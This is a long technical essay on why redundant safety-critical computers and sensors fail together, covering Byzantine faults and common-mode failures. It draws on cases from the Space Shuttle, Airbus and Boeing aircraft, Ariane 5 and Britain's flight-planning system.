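In an account reproduced in RISKS Digest (2005), Driscoll and colleagues described a series of incidents that nearly grounded an unnamed aircraft type. In theory, the aircraft had enough redundancy to tolerate at least two Byzantine faults, but its designers had not built the system to handle them. Each fault made two or three supposedly independent units fail at once. The calculated probability of random hardware failures coinciding in the reporting period was 5 × 10⁻¹³ (one in two trillion) for two failures and 6 × 10⁻²³ for three.

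After several such incidents, engineers concluded that the failures had a systematic cause. They found a fix when the fleet was only a few days from being grounded. The records are not public, so outsiders cannot check the details. But a coincidence with calculated odds of one in two trillion that happens repeatedly is strong evidence against the calculation's assumption that the failures were independent.

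The Space Shuttle case is better documented. On 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124 when one of the Shuttle's four main computers, number 4, disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, number 2 disagreed with all the others, and the launch team stopped the countdown. During troubleshooting, the last two computers disagreed with each other, so no two of the four agreed.

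The fault was in a data unit that sent messages to the computers over a shared bus, not in the computers themselves. A diode in the unit had cracked all the way through and acted as a capacitor, which made some of the bits on the bus too weak for some receivers to detect. According to Driscoll, the unit repeated the bad messages 25 times a second. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver, so it lost bits first. As the crack widened and the signal weakened further, computer 2 began to miss bits too, and later the remaining two computers disagreed with each other.

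Four computers are enough to tolerate one such fault, and NASA blames the Shuttle's fault detection and isolation logic. The Shuttle's designers had provided for input errors that reached only some of the computers, but they had not handled Byzantine faults correctly. Fourteen years earlier, Lala and Harper had noted that the Shuttle had the required number of units and connections but used the two-round exchange only for inputs its designers considered critical, although the theory requires it for every input.

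Engineers also had a warning of this problem in the laboratory, long before STS-124. A technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data bus, and the reflected signals formed a standing wave. Two computers were connected where the wave was strong and two where it was weak, so the four computers split two against two.

### Engineering answers

The computers in SIFT, a system that ran for years at NASA's Langley Research Center, exchanged values and voted on them in software, without special voting circuits. Such exchanges take computing time, and Lala and Harper write that a fault-tolerant computer can use up to half its capacity to manage redundancy.

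Draper reduced this overhead by moving the exchange into hardware. The theory requires four units that fail independently, each electrically isolated from the others and with its own power supply and clock, but not all four need to be full computers. Draper built systems of three computers plus simpler devices that only copied and forwarded data.

Lala and Harper argue that full Byzantine tolerance is also cheaper to certify. Suppose a channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the system may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Designers who plan for a list of likely faults must then show that fewer than one fault in 100,000 falls outside the list. With full Byzantine tolerance, they instead show that the system has four isolated units, the right connections and a two-round exchange. This is easier, and the proof then covers any behaviour of a single faulty unit. The argument assumes that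 the units really are isolated.

Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, writes that the Boeing 777's cockpit information system, which he helped design, has full Byzantine coverage. The flight controls have only a mechanism similar to signed messages, with less provable coverage. The flight control designers learned of the problem too late to add a full exchange, because the data network no longer had enough spare capacity.

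The cockpit system uses SAFEbus, a data bus that Hoyme and Driscoll designed at Honeywell. SAFEbus relies on self-checking pairs of processors, and each pair stops transmitting if its two processors' copies of a message differ. This turns most Byzantine faults into silence, which other units can detect. Driscoll prefers this approach to letting computers vote each other out, because one Byzantine source can lead healthy computers to remove other healthy ones.

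A self-checking pair can shut down unnecessarily if its halves receive different inputs. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight computers on an Airbus A330 shut down during a landing at Taipei, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. The command and monitor sides of each computer were not synchronised closely enough, so they read different inputs and disagreed. Daniels (2022) argues in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* that Lamport and colleagues' solution would have prevented the incident. Driscoll also considers the incident Byzantine and predicted that the recommended fixes would make a recurrence less likely without removing the underlying problem.

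The comparison inside a pair also cannot correct a signal that weakens after leaving the pair. *The real Byzantine Generals* therefore concludes that most solutions need a "Byzantine filter", a circuit that turns a Byzantine signal into a non-Byzantine one. For example, a relay can read a doubtful bit once, decide whether it is 0 or 1, and send a full-strength copy to every receiver. The relay may decide wrongly, but all the receivers get the same answer. On TTP/C, a central guardian can do this for messages with marginal timing. The guardian must fail only in ways that the other units can detect, and NASA says designers have to show this by exhaustive testing.

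### Faults in most units at once

All these theorems assume that at most *m* units are faulty. They guarantee agreement however those units behave, but they don't give the probability that more than *m* units will be faulty. Four computers with the same programming mistake can agree on their inputs and then calculate the same wrong command. Exact agreement may make this more likely, because it removes the small differences in input that might have kept one copy from triggering the mistake.

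By 1994, Lala and Harper considered the problem of random hardware faults "adequately solved". They judged that the main cause of failure in a correctly designed Byzantine-tolerant computer was now common-mode failure, a term they used broadly for common-cause failures. This judgement was the opinion of experienced designers and was not based on a count of failures. They held that redundancy offered little if any protection against common-mode failures and that no single theory covered them. They acknowledged that models for predicting these failures either did not exist or were too immature to be useful.

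Lala and Harper proposed three layers of defence against common-mode faults: avoiding them during design, removing them through testing, and tolerating the rest in operation. If each layer stopped 99% of these faults, only one in a million would get past all three. Lala and Harper conceded that this was not a rigorous analysis. Its weak point is that it assumes the layers fail independently, the same assumption that fails for redundant computers. If designers misunderstand an ambiguous requirement, testers who work from the same document may well misunderstand it too.

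## Can the voting and monitoring logic itself cause a failure?

Every channel usually uses the same redundancy management logic. Its thresholds, timers and rules for removing a unit come from a single specification, so a mistake in them is a design fault that all the channels share. The fault can stay dormant for years, because much of the logic acts only after something else has gone wrong, and testers have to think of that situation before they can test it.

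### Healthy channels that reject each other

The AFTI/F-16 was a research version of the F-16 fighter that the US Air Force and NASA flew in the 1980s. Ishmael and McMonagle's *AFTI/F-16 Flight Test Results and Lessons* describes its digital flight control system as triplex and asynchronous, meaning it had three channels, each running on its own clock. Supporters of asynchronous designs expected them to withstand lightning and electromagnetic interference better. But the channels read their sensors at different moments, so they could run different control laws where the program chose between two branches, like the computers with altimeters reading 199 and 201 feet.

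Mackall's *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (1988) documented the programme for NASA, and the computer scientist John Rushby drew on it in *Formal Methods and Digital Systems Validation for Airborne Systems* (1993). According to Rushby, on flight 44 the differences in timing combined with sensor noise, and each channel declared the other two failed. The aircraft had an analogue back-up, but the logic did not select it because the designers had not anticipated two channels failing at once. The pilot flew home on a single digital channel, although no hardware had failed.

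Engineers traced a series of false failure indications to one branching point in the roll control. Their first repair changed the software so that the channels would vote on which branch to take. They simulated and tested the change extensively, but the indications came back on the next flight because the program still used each channel's own unvoted value after the vote. Mackall, quoted by Rushby, called the asynchronous system untestable because nobody could try every possible timing relationship between the computers.

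### One monitor in three computers

Almost four decades later, a similar combination of loose timing and a change of control law disabled the three primary computers of the China Airlines A330 at Taipei. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the findings of Taiwan's safety board, which gave the root cause as an "undue triggering" of a monitor that compares the rudder commands from the command and monitor sides of each computer.

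At touchdown, the computers switch from the control law for flight to the one for the ground. The two sides of a computer were far enough out of step that they switched at different times. The pilot was pressing the rudder pedals at that moment, and the two sides' rudder commands briefly differed by more than the threshold. The difference might have stayed below the threshold if the pedals had been centred.

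Passing control to the next computer helps if the reason for the shutdown lies inside the first one. Here it lay in the landing itself. The other primary computers had the same monitor, received the same pedal inputs and were going through the same change of law, so they shut down almost at the same time. (The two inertial units of the Ariane 5 rocket also shut themselves down for a shared reason in 1996.)

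The secondary computers could still move the control surfaces, but the automatic ground spoilers, the automatic brakes and the thrust reversers depended on the primary computers. In reacting to a rudder error that no faulty part was causing, the monitor had disabled most of the aircraft's means of stopping on a wet runway. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the crew braked manually, and none of the 87 people on board was hurt.

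### How spikes passed a spike filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to wrong data from one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, and to an algorithm in the flight control computers that was supposed to keep such data out.

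The important measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers respond to a high value by pushing the nose down. They normally used the mean of the values from units 1 and 2, and checked that all three units' values were consistent. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 deviated significantly from the other two, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than a second, they stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight.

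The two timers make sense together if a fault is either brief or lasting. After 1.2 seconds, a brief fault should be over, and a lasting one should have led the computers to reject the unit. The algorithm therefore returned to the live values at that point. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and a spike reads 50:

1. At 0 seconds, unit 1 jumps to 50 degrees. The computers detect the deviation and hold the last good value, 2 degrees.
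2. The spike ends after a fraction of a second. It was too short for the computers to reject unit 1.
3. At 1.2 seconds, the hold expires and the computers return to the mean of units 1 and 2.
4. A second spike is present at that moment. The mean of 50 and 2 is 26 degrees, which looks like a stall, and the computers command the nose down.

Two spikes half a second apart would have done no harm, because the hold would have covered both. Spikes two seconds apart would also have been harmless, because the second would have started a new hold. The computers therefore filtered the spikes from unit 1 for two minutes, and the aircraft flew normally until two spikes came with the wrong spacing. Less than three minutes later, another pair came with the wrong spacing, and the aircraft pitched down again, less severely.

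Having three flight control computers did not help, because they used the same algorithm. A monitor side that applies the same rule to the same data calculates the same wrong command, so it detects no discrepancy. Mid-value selection would have stopped the spikes without a timer, because the middle value of 50, 2 and 2 is 2. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that, according to the ATSB, incorrect data from any one unit cannot affect it.

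The faulty unit probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. It flagged its inertial data as invalid but sent its air data as valid, and its built-in tests did not cover this kind of error. The ATSB found only three cases of this fault in over 128 million operating hours for that type of unit, and could not establish what triggered them.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in 1991 and 1992 had all missed the flaw in the algorithm. The ATSB still concluded that the algorithm met the certification standard. It classed the effect as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and this was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours. That is a rate of about 4 in 100 million per flight hour, below the usual limit of 1 in 10 million for a hazardous condition. But a single event gives only a rough estimate, and this one is also consistent with a true rate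 five times higher, which would be above the limit. Nobody could have done this calculation when the aircraft entered service, because nobody knew that the flaw existed.

### A failed sensor returns

The computers had not yet rejected the unit that produced the spikes on flight 72, but the wrong data on Malaysia Airlines flight 124, three years earlier, came from a sensor that the software had rejected long before.

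The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 that was climbing out of Perth on 1 August 2005 when its crew saw a low-airspeed message. The airspeed display then showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The autopilot raised the nose. The aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet and lost speed, according to an FAA directive quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control*. The crew disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth.

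The 777 has one main air data inertial reference unit, with built-in redundancy. It contains six accelerometers, more than it needs, and its software excludes any that fail. On the aircraft that flew flight 124, one accelerometer had failed in 2001 and given false high readings, so the software excluded it. The unit stayed in service for four more years, as its design allowed. When another accelerometer failed during flight 124, the software should have used the remaining four. Instead, it began to use the one that had failed in 2001.

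Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, quote the ATSB's finding that the software allowed "inputs from a known faulty accelerometer" to reach the primary flight computers and the autopilot. The anomaly was in the unit's original software, but testing had not revealed it because a test would have had to reproduce two separate failures in the right order. Voting among the three flight computers could not correct the error because all three received their data from the same unit.

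A mid-value selection function in the flight computers moderated the effect of the false accelerations. According to Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment*, Boeing had kept the function because leaving it in was easier than taking it out.

"Failure masking" in the paper's title refers to a side effect of all fault tolerance. When a unit keeps working well after a failure, the airline has little reason to replace it, so the unit may have less protection against the next failure than its designers provided.

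### The A320 software recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, and there were 22 minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text copied by NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed engaged. A preliminary notice from the French investigation bureau, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when one elevator and aileron computer hands control to the other. In its own report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue blamed the second of the two computers, which had displayed a pitch fault.

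Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a memory cell or a processor. The suspected problem was L104, a recent software standard for the ELAC, and regulators ordered airlines to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. The worst outcome regulators considered was an elevator movement strong enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

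The cause had not been established by late August 2026, when the NTSB's investigation was still open. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July to replace an emergency order, describes an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Passengers who are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales, dispute the radiation theory. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers point out that the French bureau mentioned a switchover and not radiation. The two explanations are compatible, since radiation could have flipped a bit and caused the fault that led to the switchover.

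Redundancy handles a single flipped bit well. Brian Jepson, quoted by Chambers in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, asked why a flight control system should be susceptible to a single event at all. A bit that flips in an ELAC's command or monitor side should make the two sides disagree, and the computer should then shut off in much less than four seconds.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, presents his explanation as a guess. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software lacked adequate protection for critical data, such as storing three copies. He had used this method in the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, and restored a corrupted copy from the others.

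It is also possible that both sides of the computer used the same corrupted value, or that the handover itself moved the elevator. The published findings do not show which of these happened. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the update as protection against loss of control in flight. If Daniels is right, adding this protection created a way to bypass an older one.

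### Can more redundancy mean less safety?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. Safety devices add parts and interactions, so they can cause accidents as well as prevent them. In one of Perrow's examples, a metal plate added as a safety measure to the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose in 1966, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

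The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about guarding nuclear facilities. He argues that each added unit brings a small chance of disabling all the others, as when an aircraft engine explodes. Suppose a system needs only one working unit, and each unit has a 1 in 100 chance of failing alone and a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a way that destroys the system.

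| Units | All fail separately, per 100,000 missions | One unit disables the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4 | 4.0 |

A fourth unit makes this system slightly worse, but the second and third made it more than 300 times better. The argument therefore supports adding units only up to the right number. That number depends on the 1 in 100,000 figure, which is the one designers are least likely to know.

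Sagan's other two points are that guards who know others are on duty may be less vigilant, and that managers who feel protected may take greater risks. Airlines use some of their redundancy to stay on schedule. For example, a 777 can fly with a failed computer lane, but only within time limits that regulators approve. The accelerometer that failed in 2001 is a better example of Sagan's concern, because the unit could keep flying with it for years.

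John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation regulation, argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that redundancy is a way of proving reliability as well as achieving it. Nobody can test a system for long enough to show that it fails only once in a billion hours, but a manufacturer can test redundant units for higher failure rates and multiply those rates together. The proof requires that the units fail independently and that the logic managing them almost never fails. That logic would then need its own proof, to the same standard.

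Some of the aircraft cases support these arguments more strongly than others. On the AFTI/F-16 and at Taipei, comparing healthy computers with each other caused the failure, and a computer that wasn't compared with another would have kept working. On flight 72, by contrast, an aircraft that relied on unit 1 alone would have received every spike, not just the few with the wrong spacing, so its incomplete redundancy was still much better than none. On flight 124, redundancy worked for four years but then masked how little of it was left.

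The service record is strong evidence against the claim that redundancy makes airliners less safe overall. If a single channel with no backup failed once in 100,000 hours, it would have failed about 280 times in the 28 million hours that the A330 and A340 had flown by the time of the ATSB's report. The flaw in the angle-of-attack algorithm caused one upset in that time, and the aircraft landed safely. Even if the logic had caused ten more upsets that nobody recognised, the total would be far below 280. Airbus's yearly accident statistics also show fewer fatal accidents per flight for fly-by-wire airliners than for the previous generation, although newer aircraft also have better terrain warnings and displays, so redundancy cannot explain all of the improvement.

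Downer's narrower point still holds, that multiplying the failure rates of channels does not predict the failures that remain. None of these events appeared in the calculations, because each came from an interaction that the designers had not thought of. In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer credits the airliners' safety record largely to long experience with similar designs, close investigation of failures and cautious change. The responses to flights 72 and 124 fit this account, since the manufacturers corrected the logic after investigators found the flaw. On this account, a good record is also limited evidence that new software is safe. The A320 had been in service for more than 35 years by October 2025, but the hours it had flown with earlier ELAC software did not test the functions that L104 added.

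## Why do identical computers fail at the same moment?

A program is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same result. Engineers want control software to be deterministic so that they can repeat a test and get the same answer. But if two computers run the same faulty program and both receive the data that trigger the fault, both go wrong at the same instruction. A backup running the same program can take over when a part breaks in the first computer, but it does not protect against a mistake in the program because it contains the same mistake.

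The time between the failures depends on when each copy processes the data that trigger the fault. It was about a twentieth of a second on the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and less than 20 seconds in Britain's flight-plan system in 2023. On the Boeing 787, four units could have failed at the same moment.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The first Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about half a minute after lift-off. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired.

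The rocket had two inertial reference units to measure its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. Each had its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and computer. One unit was active and the other was on hot standby, which means that it was running and could take over at once. The main computer was supposed to switch to the standby if the active unit failed. Counting from main engine ignition, about seven seconds before lift-off, the failure went as follows:

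1. At 36.7 seconds, the standby unit's program tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer. The largest value that such an integer can hold is 32,767, and the number was larger. This raised an exception, the signal that a program cannot carry out an operation, and the unit shut down its processor.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. The standby had stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle, so the main computer had nothing to switch to.
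3. The active unit put out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
4. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight. Aerodynamic forces broke it up at 39 seconds, and it destroyed itself as designed.

Separate sensors did not help, because both sets measured the motion of the same rocket. Its horizontal velocity increased five times as fast as Ariane 4's, so the values in both units exceeded the limit at almost the same time. The calculation was left over from Ariane 4 and served no purpose after Ariane 5 lifted off.

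The programmers had found seven variables that could overflow in such a conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but this was wrong for horizontal velocity.

According to Lions, however, the overflow alone did not cause the flight to fail. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing the details and stopping its processor. A stopped unit could not be used again during the flight because recalculating the rocket's attitude after a shutdown is too difficult. The board traced this rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures".

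The rule makes sense for such failures because a healthy unit is ready to replace the broken one. On Flight 501, it disabled two units that had no physical fault.

The same assumption affected other parts of the project. The telemetry could send failure details only from the first unit to fail, so investigators had to find the other unit among debris scattered over swamp and savanna. Before the flight, engineers had simulated equipment failures and recovery using software models instead of the real inertial units. These models could show how the rocket would cope with losing a unit, but they did not contain the real units' programming mistakes.

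The board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data" and that, where technically feasible, exceptions be confined to the task in which they arise. More generally, it wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, whereas the Ariane programme had assumed the opposite. ESA announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the inertial units would no longer shut down their processors when they detected a fault, and that the programme would review how it managed double failures.

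### The Boeing 787's generators

The data that trigger a shared mistake don't have to come from a sensor. On the Boeing 787, the passing of time was enough.

The aircraft has four main generator control units, which serve the generators on its engines. The FAA reported in the Federal Register (2015) that, in Boeing's laboratory testing, a software counter inside each unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into failsafe mode. If all four units had been powered up at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode together. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, in any phase of flight, and the pilots could lose control.

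The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but 248 days fits a common type, a signed 32-bit integer, if it counts hundredths of a second. Such an integer can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1, so it overflows at a count of 2³¹:

2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds

21,474,836 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = 248.55 days

The usual redundancy calculation misses this danger because it assumes that units fail independently. If each of four units failed at random about once in 248 days, or 5,952 hours, the chance that all four would fail in one particular hour would be (1/5,952)⁴, or about one in a quadrillion. But four units with identical counters started together are certain to fail in the same hour, and anyone who knows when they were started can calculate that hour.

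The FAA ordered airlines to power down each aircraft at least every 120 days, and estimated that each power-down would take one hour of work and cost $85. Two intervals total 240 days, so even an airline that missed one power-down would stay below the limit. The counters all restart together and therefore stay synchronized, so the procedure works only by resetting them before they overflow. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) introduced the permanent fix by requiring new software in all six of the aircraft's generator control units.

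### The UK flight-plan failure

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, Britain's air traffic control provider, NATS, lost its automatic processing of flight plans for about six hours. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel for the country's aviation regulator, the CAA, estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people and likely cost £75 million to £100 million.

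The system's task was to extract the British part of each aircraft's route and pass it to controllers. It had a primary and a secondary computer, in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. Both ran the same software on the same type of hardware. They failed on the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

1. The airline's plan included a waypoint with the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes flight plans in Europe, added more waypoints to the plan, as it normally does. One of them was Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.
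2. The primary computer found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and began to look for the exit point. The first two candidates did not appear in the airline's original plan, so the program moved on to the third, Deauville.
3. It searched the original plan for DVL and found Devil's Lake. The aircraft now seemed to leave British airspace before it had entered.
4. The program raised an exception and put the computer into maintenance mode, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.
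5. The secondary computer took over, received the same plan and went through the same steps.

Both computers stopped within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this combination occurring, which NATS says requires six separate conditions.

Restarting the computers brought the fault back because a message-handling system upstream kept each plan in a queue until it received an acknowledgement, and the flight-plan computers stopped before they could send one. Every time engineers restored the connection, the same plan arrived first and stopped the system again. The engineers believed no data were getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan and searched for a more complex fault. The manufacturer's staff isolated the plan about four and a half hours after the failure began.

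By then, NATS had severely restricted air traffic. The automatic system could handle about 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter only about 60 by hand.

### Ways to keep one copy running

In all three cases, the copies received the same input, ran the same code and had the same built-in reaction to something unexpected.

| Case | Shared input | Mistake in the code | Reaction | Time between failures |
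|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The rocket's motion | Number too large for its format | Processor stops | About 0.05 seconds |
| Boeing 787 | Time since power-up | Counter overflows | Failsafe mode | None, if powered up together |
| UK flight plans | One flight plan | Wrong waypoint matched | Maintenance mode | Less than 20 seconds |

Staggered restarts would have helped most on the 787. If technicians power up the four generator control units a day apart, the counters overflow a day apart. The crew loses one unit, and mechanics have time to deal with the others. In the UK, the time of the restart made no difference because the same plan was always waiting in the queue.

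On Ariane 5, starting the two units at slightly different times would not have prevented the failure, because the rocket's velocity triggered it. A larger difference could have saved the flight by luck. The unnecessary calculation ran for 50 seconds after a unit entered flight mode, which both units did three seconds before ignition. A unit that had entered flight mode 11 seconds earlier would have finished the calculation 36 seconds after ignition, just before the overflow.

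Running different code on each unit would have helped on the 787 even if every version had contained an overflow. A unit that counted thousandths of a second in a 32-bit counter would have failed sooner, after about 25 days, but the other three would have kept running.

In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the problem flight plan through the original 2018 version of the UK system's software. That version also lacked the logic to avoid the wrong match, but a separate check rejected the resulting route, sent the plan for manual handling and let the system continue. The manufacturer had left this check out when it rewrote much of the program in 2021. A secondary computer with the 2018 check would therefore have kept working. However, NATS could not simply have kept the old version, because a change to the airspace required the rewrite.

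NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to using diverse software is the cost of developing, integrating and assuring it. NATS does use diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communications. The panel recommended that NATS review where its software is diverse and where it is not.

On Ariane 5, a second, separately written program might have used a protected conversion. But if its programmers had followed the same specification, the program would still have kept the unnecessary calculation running and stopped the processor at any exception. The programmers would also have lacked the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. Experiments are needed to measure how often separately written programs fail on different inputs.

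Degraded output would probably have saved Ariane 5. The calculation that failed was of no use after lift-off, so a unit that abandoned it could have kept sending attitude data. In the UK failure, the system could likewise have set one flight plan aside and continued with the rest. Even at a manual rate of 60 plans an hour, staff could have entered that one in about a minute.

NATS defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not detect whether one plan or many were affected. The manufacturer said that the system must not lose messages, because later changes to a flight may depend on earlier ones. The panel disagreed and concluded that the system should have been able to quarantine the plan. The test of the 2018 software supports that conclusion, at least for this plan. Stopping was still much safer for NATS than for Ariane 5, because NATS could reduce the number of flights, while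 a rocket in flight needs continuous guidance. NATS recorded no safety incidents as a result of the failure.

The advice to keep sending data also has a risk. On Qantas flight 72, the faulty unit kept sending air data marked as valid, and the flight control computers acted on its false spikes. On Ariane 5, the main computer treated a diagnostic pattern as an attitude measurement. A unit that continues after an error must therefore mark its doubtful outputs, and the receiving computer needs a safe way to fly with them.

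## Why did several sensors not protect Air France 447 and the 737 MAX?

Sensors on the same aircraft can fail together because they are exposed to the same conditions and often come from the same factory. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 in 2009, and frozen water jammed two angle-of-attack sensors on an A320 that crashed off Perpignan in 2008. In contrast, only one angle-of-attack sensor had failed on each of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, but the function that pushed the nose down did not use the working one.

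### How ice blocks an airspeed probe

An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that point forwards into the airflow. Air that enters a probe comes to rest, and its pressure rises to the total pressure, *P*(total). Openings elsewhere on the aircraft measure the static pressure of the surrounding air, *P*(static). From the ratio of the two, computers calculate the Mach number *M*, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

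*M*² = 5 × [(*P*(total) ÷ *P*(static))^(2/7) − 1]

At Mach 0.8, the total pressure is 52% higher than the static pressure.

Each pitot probe has an electric heater and holes that drain water. Ice crystals in high storm clouds bounce off the outside of the probe, so no ice builds up there, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater and drains can clear them, they pile up and obstruct it. The measured total pressure then drops towards the static pressure. If the total pressure reads only 6% higher than the static pressure, the computers calculate Mach 0.3. The tube usually clears within a minute or two after the aircraft leaves the worst of the crystals.

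A false Mach number also corrupts other calculations. The table shows the effect on an A330-200 at 35,000 feet with a 30-knot headwind.

| Quantity | True value | Value with blocked probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Airspeed on the pilots' displays | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
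| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

### Three probes in one cloud

Air France 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. It had three pitot probes, one each for the captain, the first officer and the standby instruments. Each probe had its own heating controller and supplied its own air data unit, so a broken heater or a computer fault would have affected only one airspeed reading. But all three were the same model, the Thales C16195AA, and flew into the same cloud.

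The A330's primary flight computers normally use the middle of the three airspeeds. If one differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and change to alternate law, a simpler control law with fewer protections. A separate monitor triggers alternate law if the selected airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. In still air, a real loss of speed that fast would be a deceleration of 1.6 g. The autopilot's computers make their own comparison and need at least two valid air data units.

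| Time (UTC) | Airspeed readings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:03.5 to 2:10:05 | First officer's falls | |
| 2:10:04 to 2:10:05 | Captain's falls for less than a second | Autopilot disconnects, alternate law begins |
| 2:10:07 to 2:10:10 | Standby falls | Automatic thrust control and flight guidance on the displays are lost |
| 2:10:08 | Captain's falls again | |
| From 2:10:46 | Captain's and first officer's are correct | Alternate law remains |

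When two of the three airspeed readings were low, the middle value was low too, and the monitor for sudden drops reacted to this fall. A voter that checked only for agreement might have accepted two similar low readings and rejected a correct third. The computers had detected the problem but had no reliable airspeed. They also latched the change to alternate law, so the aircraft stayed in it until the end of the flight even though the probes had cleared.

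The loss of reliable airspeed data also affected the stall warning, which used the angle-of-attack sensors but had a threshold that depended on the Mach number. When all three Mach readings were falsely low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the measured angles, and the warning stopped. The computers also treated all three angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever all three airspeed readings were below 60 knots, a rule meant to prevent false warnings when the airflow is too weak to position the sensors. This rule silenced the warning again later, after the aircraft had stalled, although the angle-of-attack sensors still worked.

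### The earlier blockages

Airbus already knew that several probes could ice up at the same time. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 incidents on A330s and A340s in which water or ice had probably obstructed at least two probes. Nine of these occurred in 2008, and Airbus could not explain the increase.

Independent blockages are a poor explanation for 16 joint blockages. If each probe is blocked at rate λ for a time τ, at least two of three independent probes are blocked together at a rate of about 6λ²τ, the same formula as for spurious trips in a 2-out-of-3 system. The A330 and A340 fleets had flown 28 million hours by 2011. If each probe stayed blocked for two minutes, it would have to ice up about once every 600 hours to produce 16 joint blockages in that time. An aircraft flown as much as the one lost on flight 447 would then have had a blocked probe roughly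 every two weeks, and airlines could hardly have missed that.

The autopilot disconnected in all 13 earlier events that investigators examined in detail, and in 12 the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. In two cases, an autopilot came back into use while two probes were blocked. Their airspeeds were wrong but agreed with each other, which met the computers' condition for a trustworthy airspeed.

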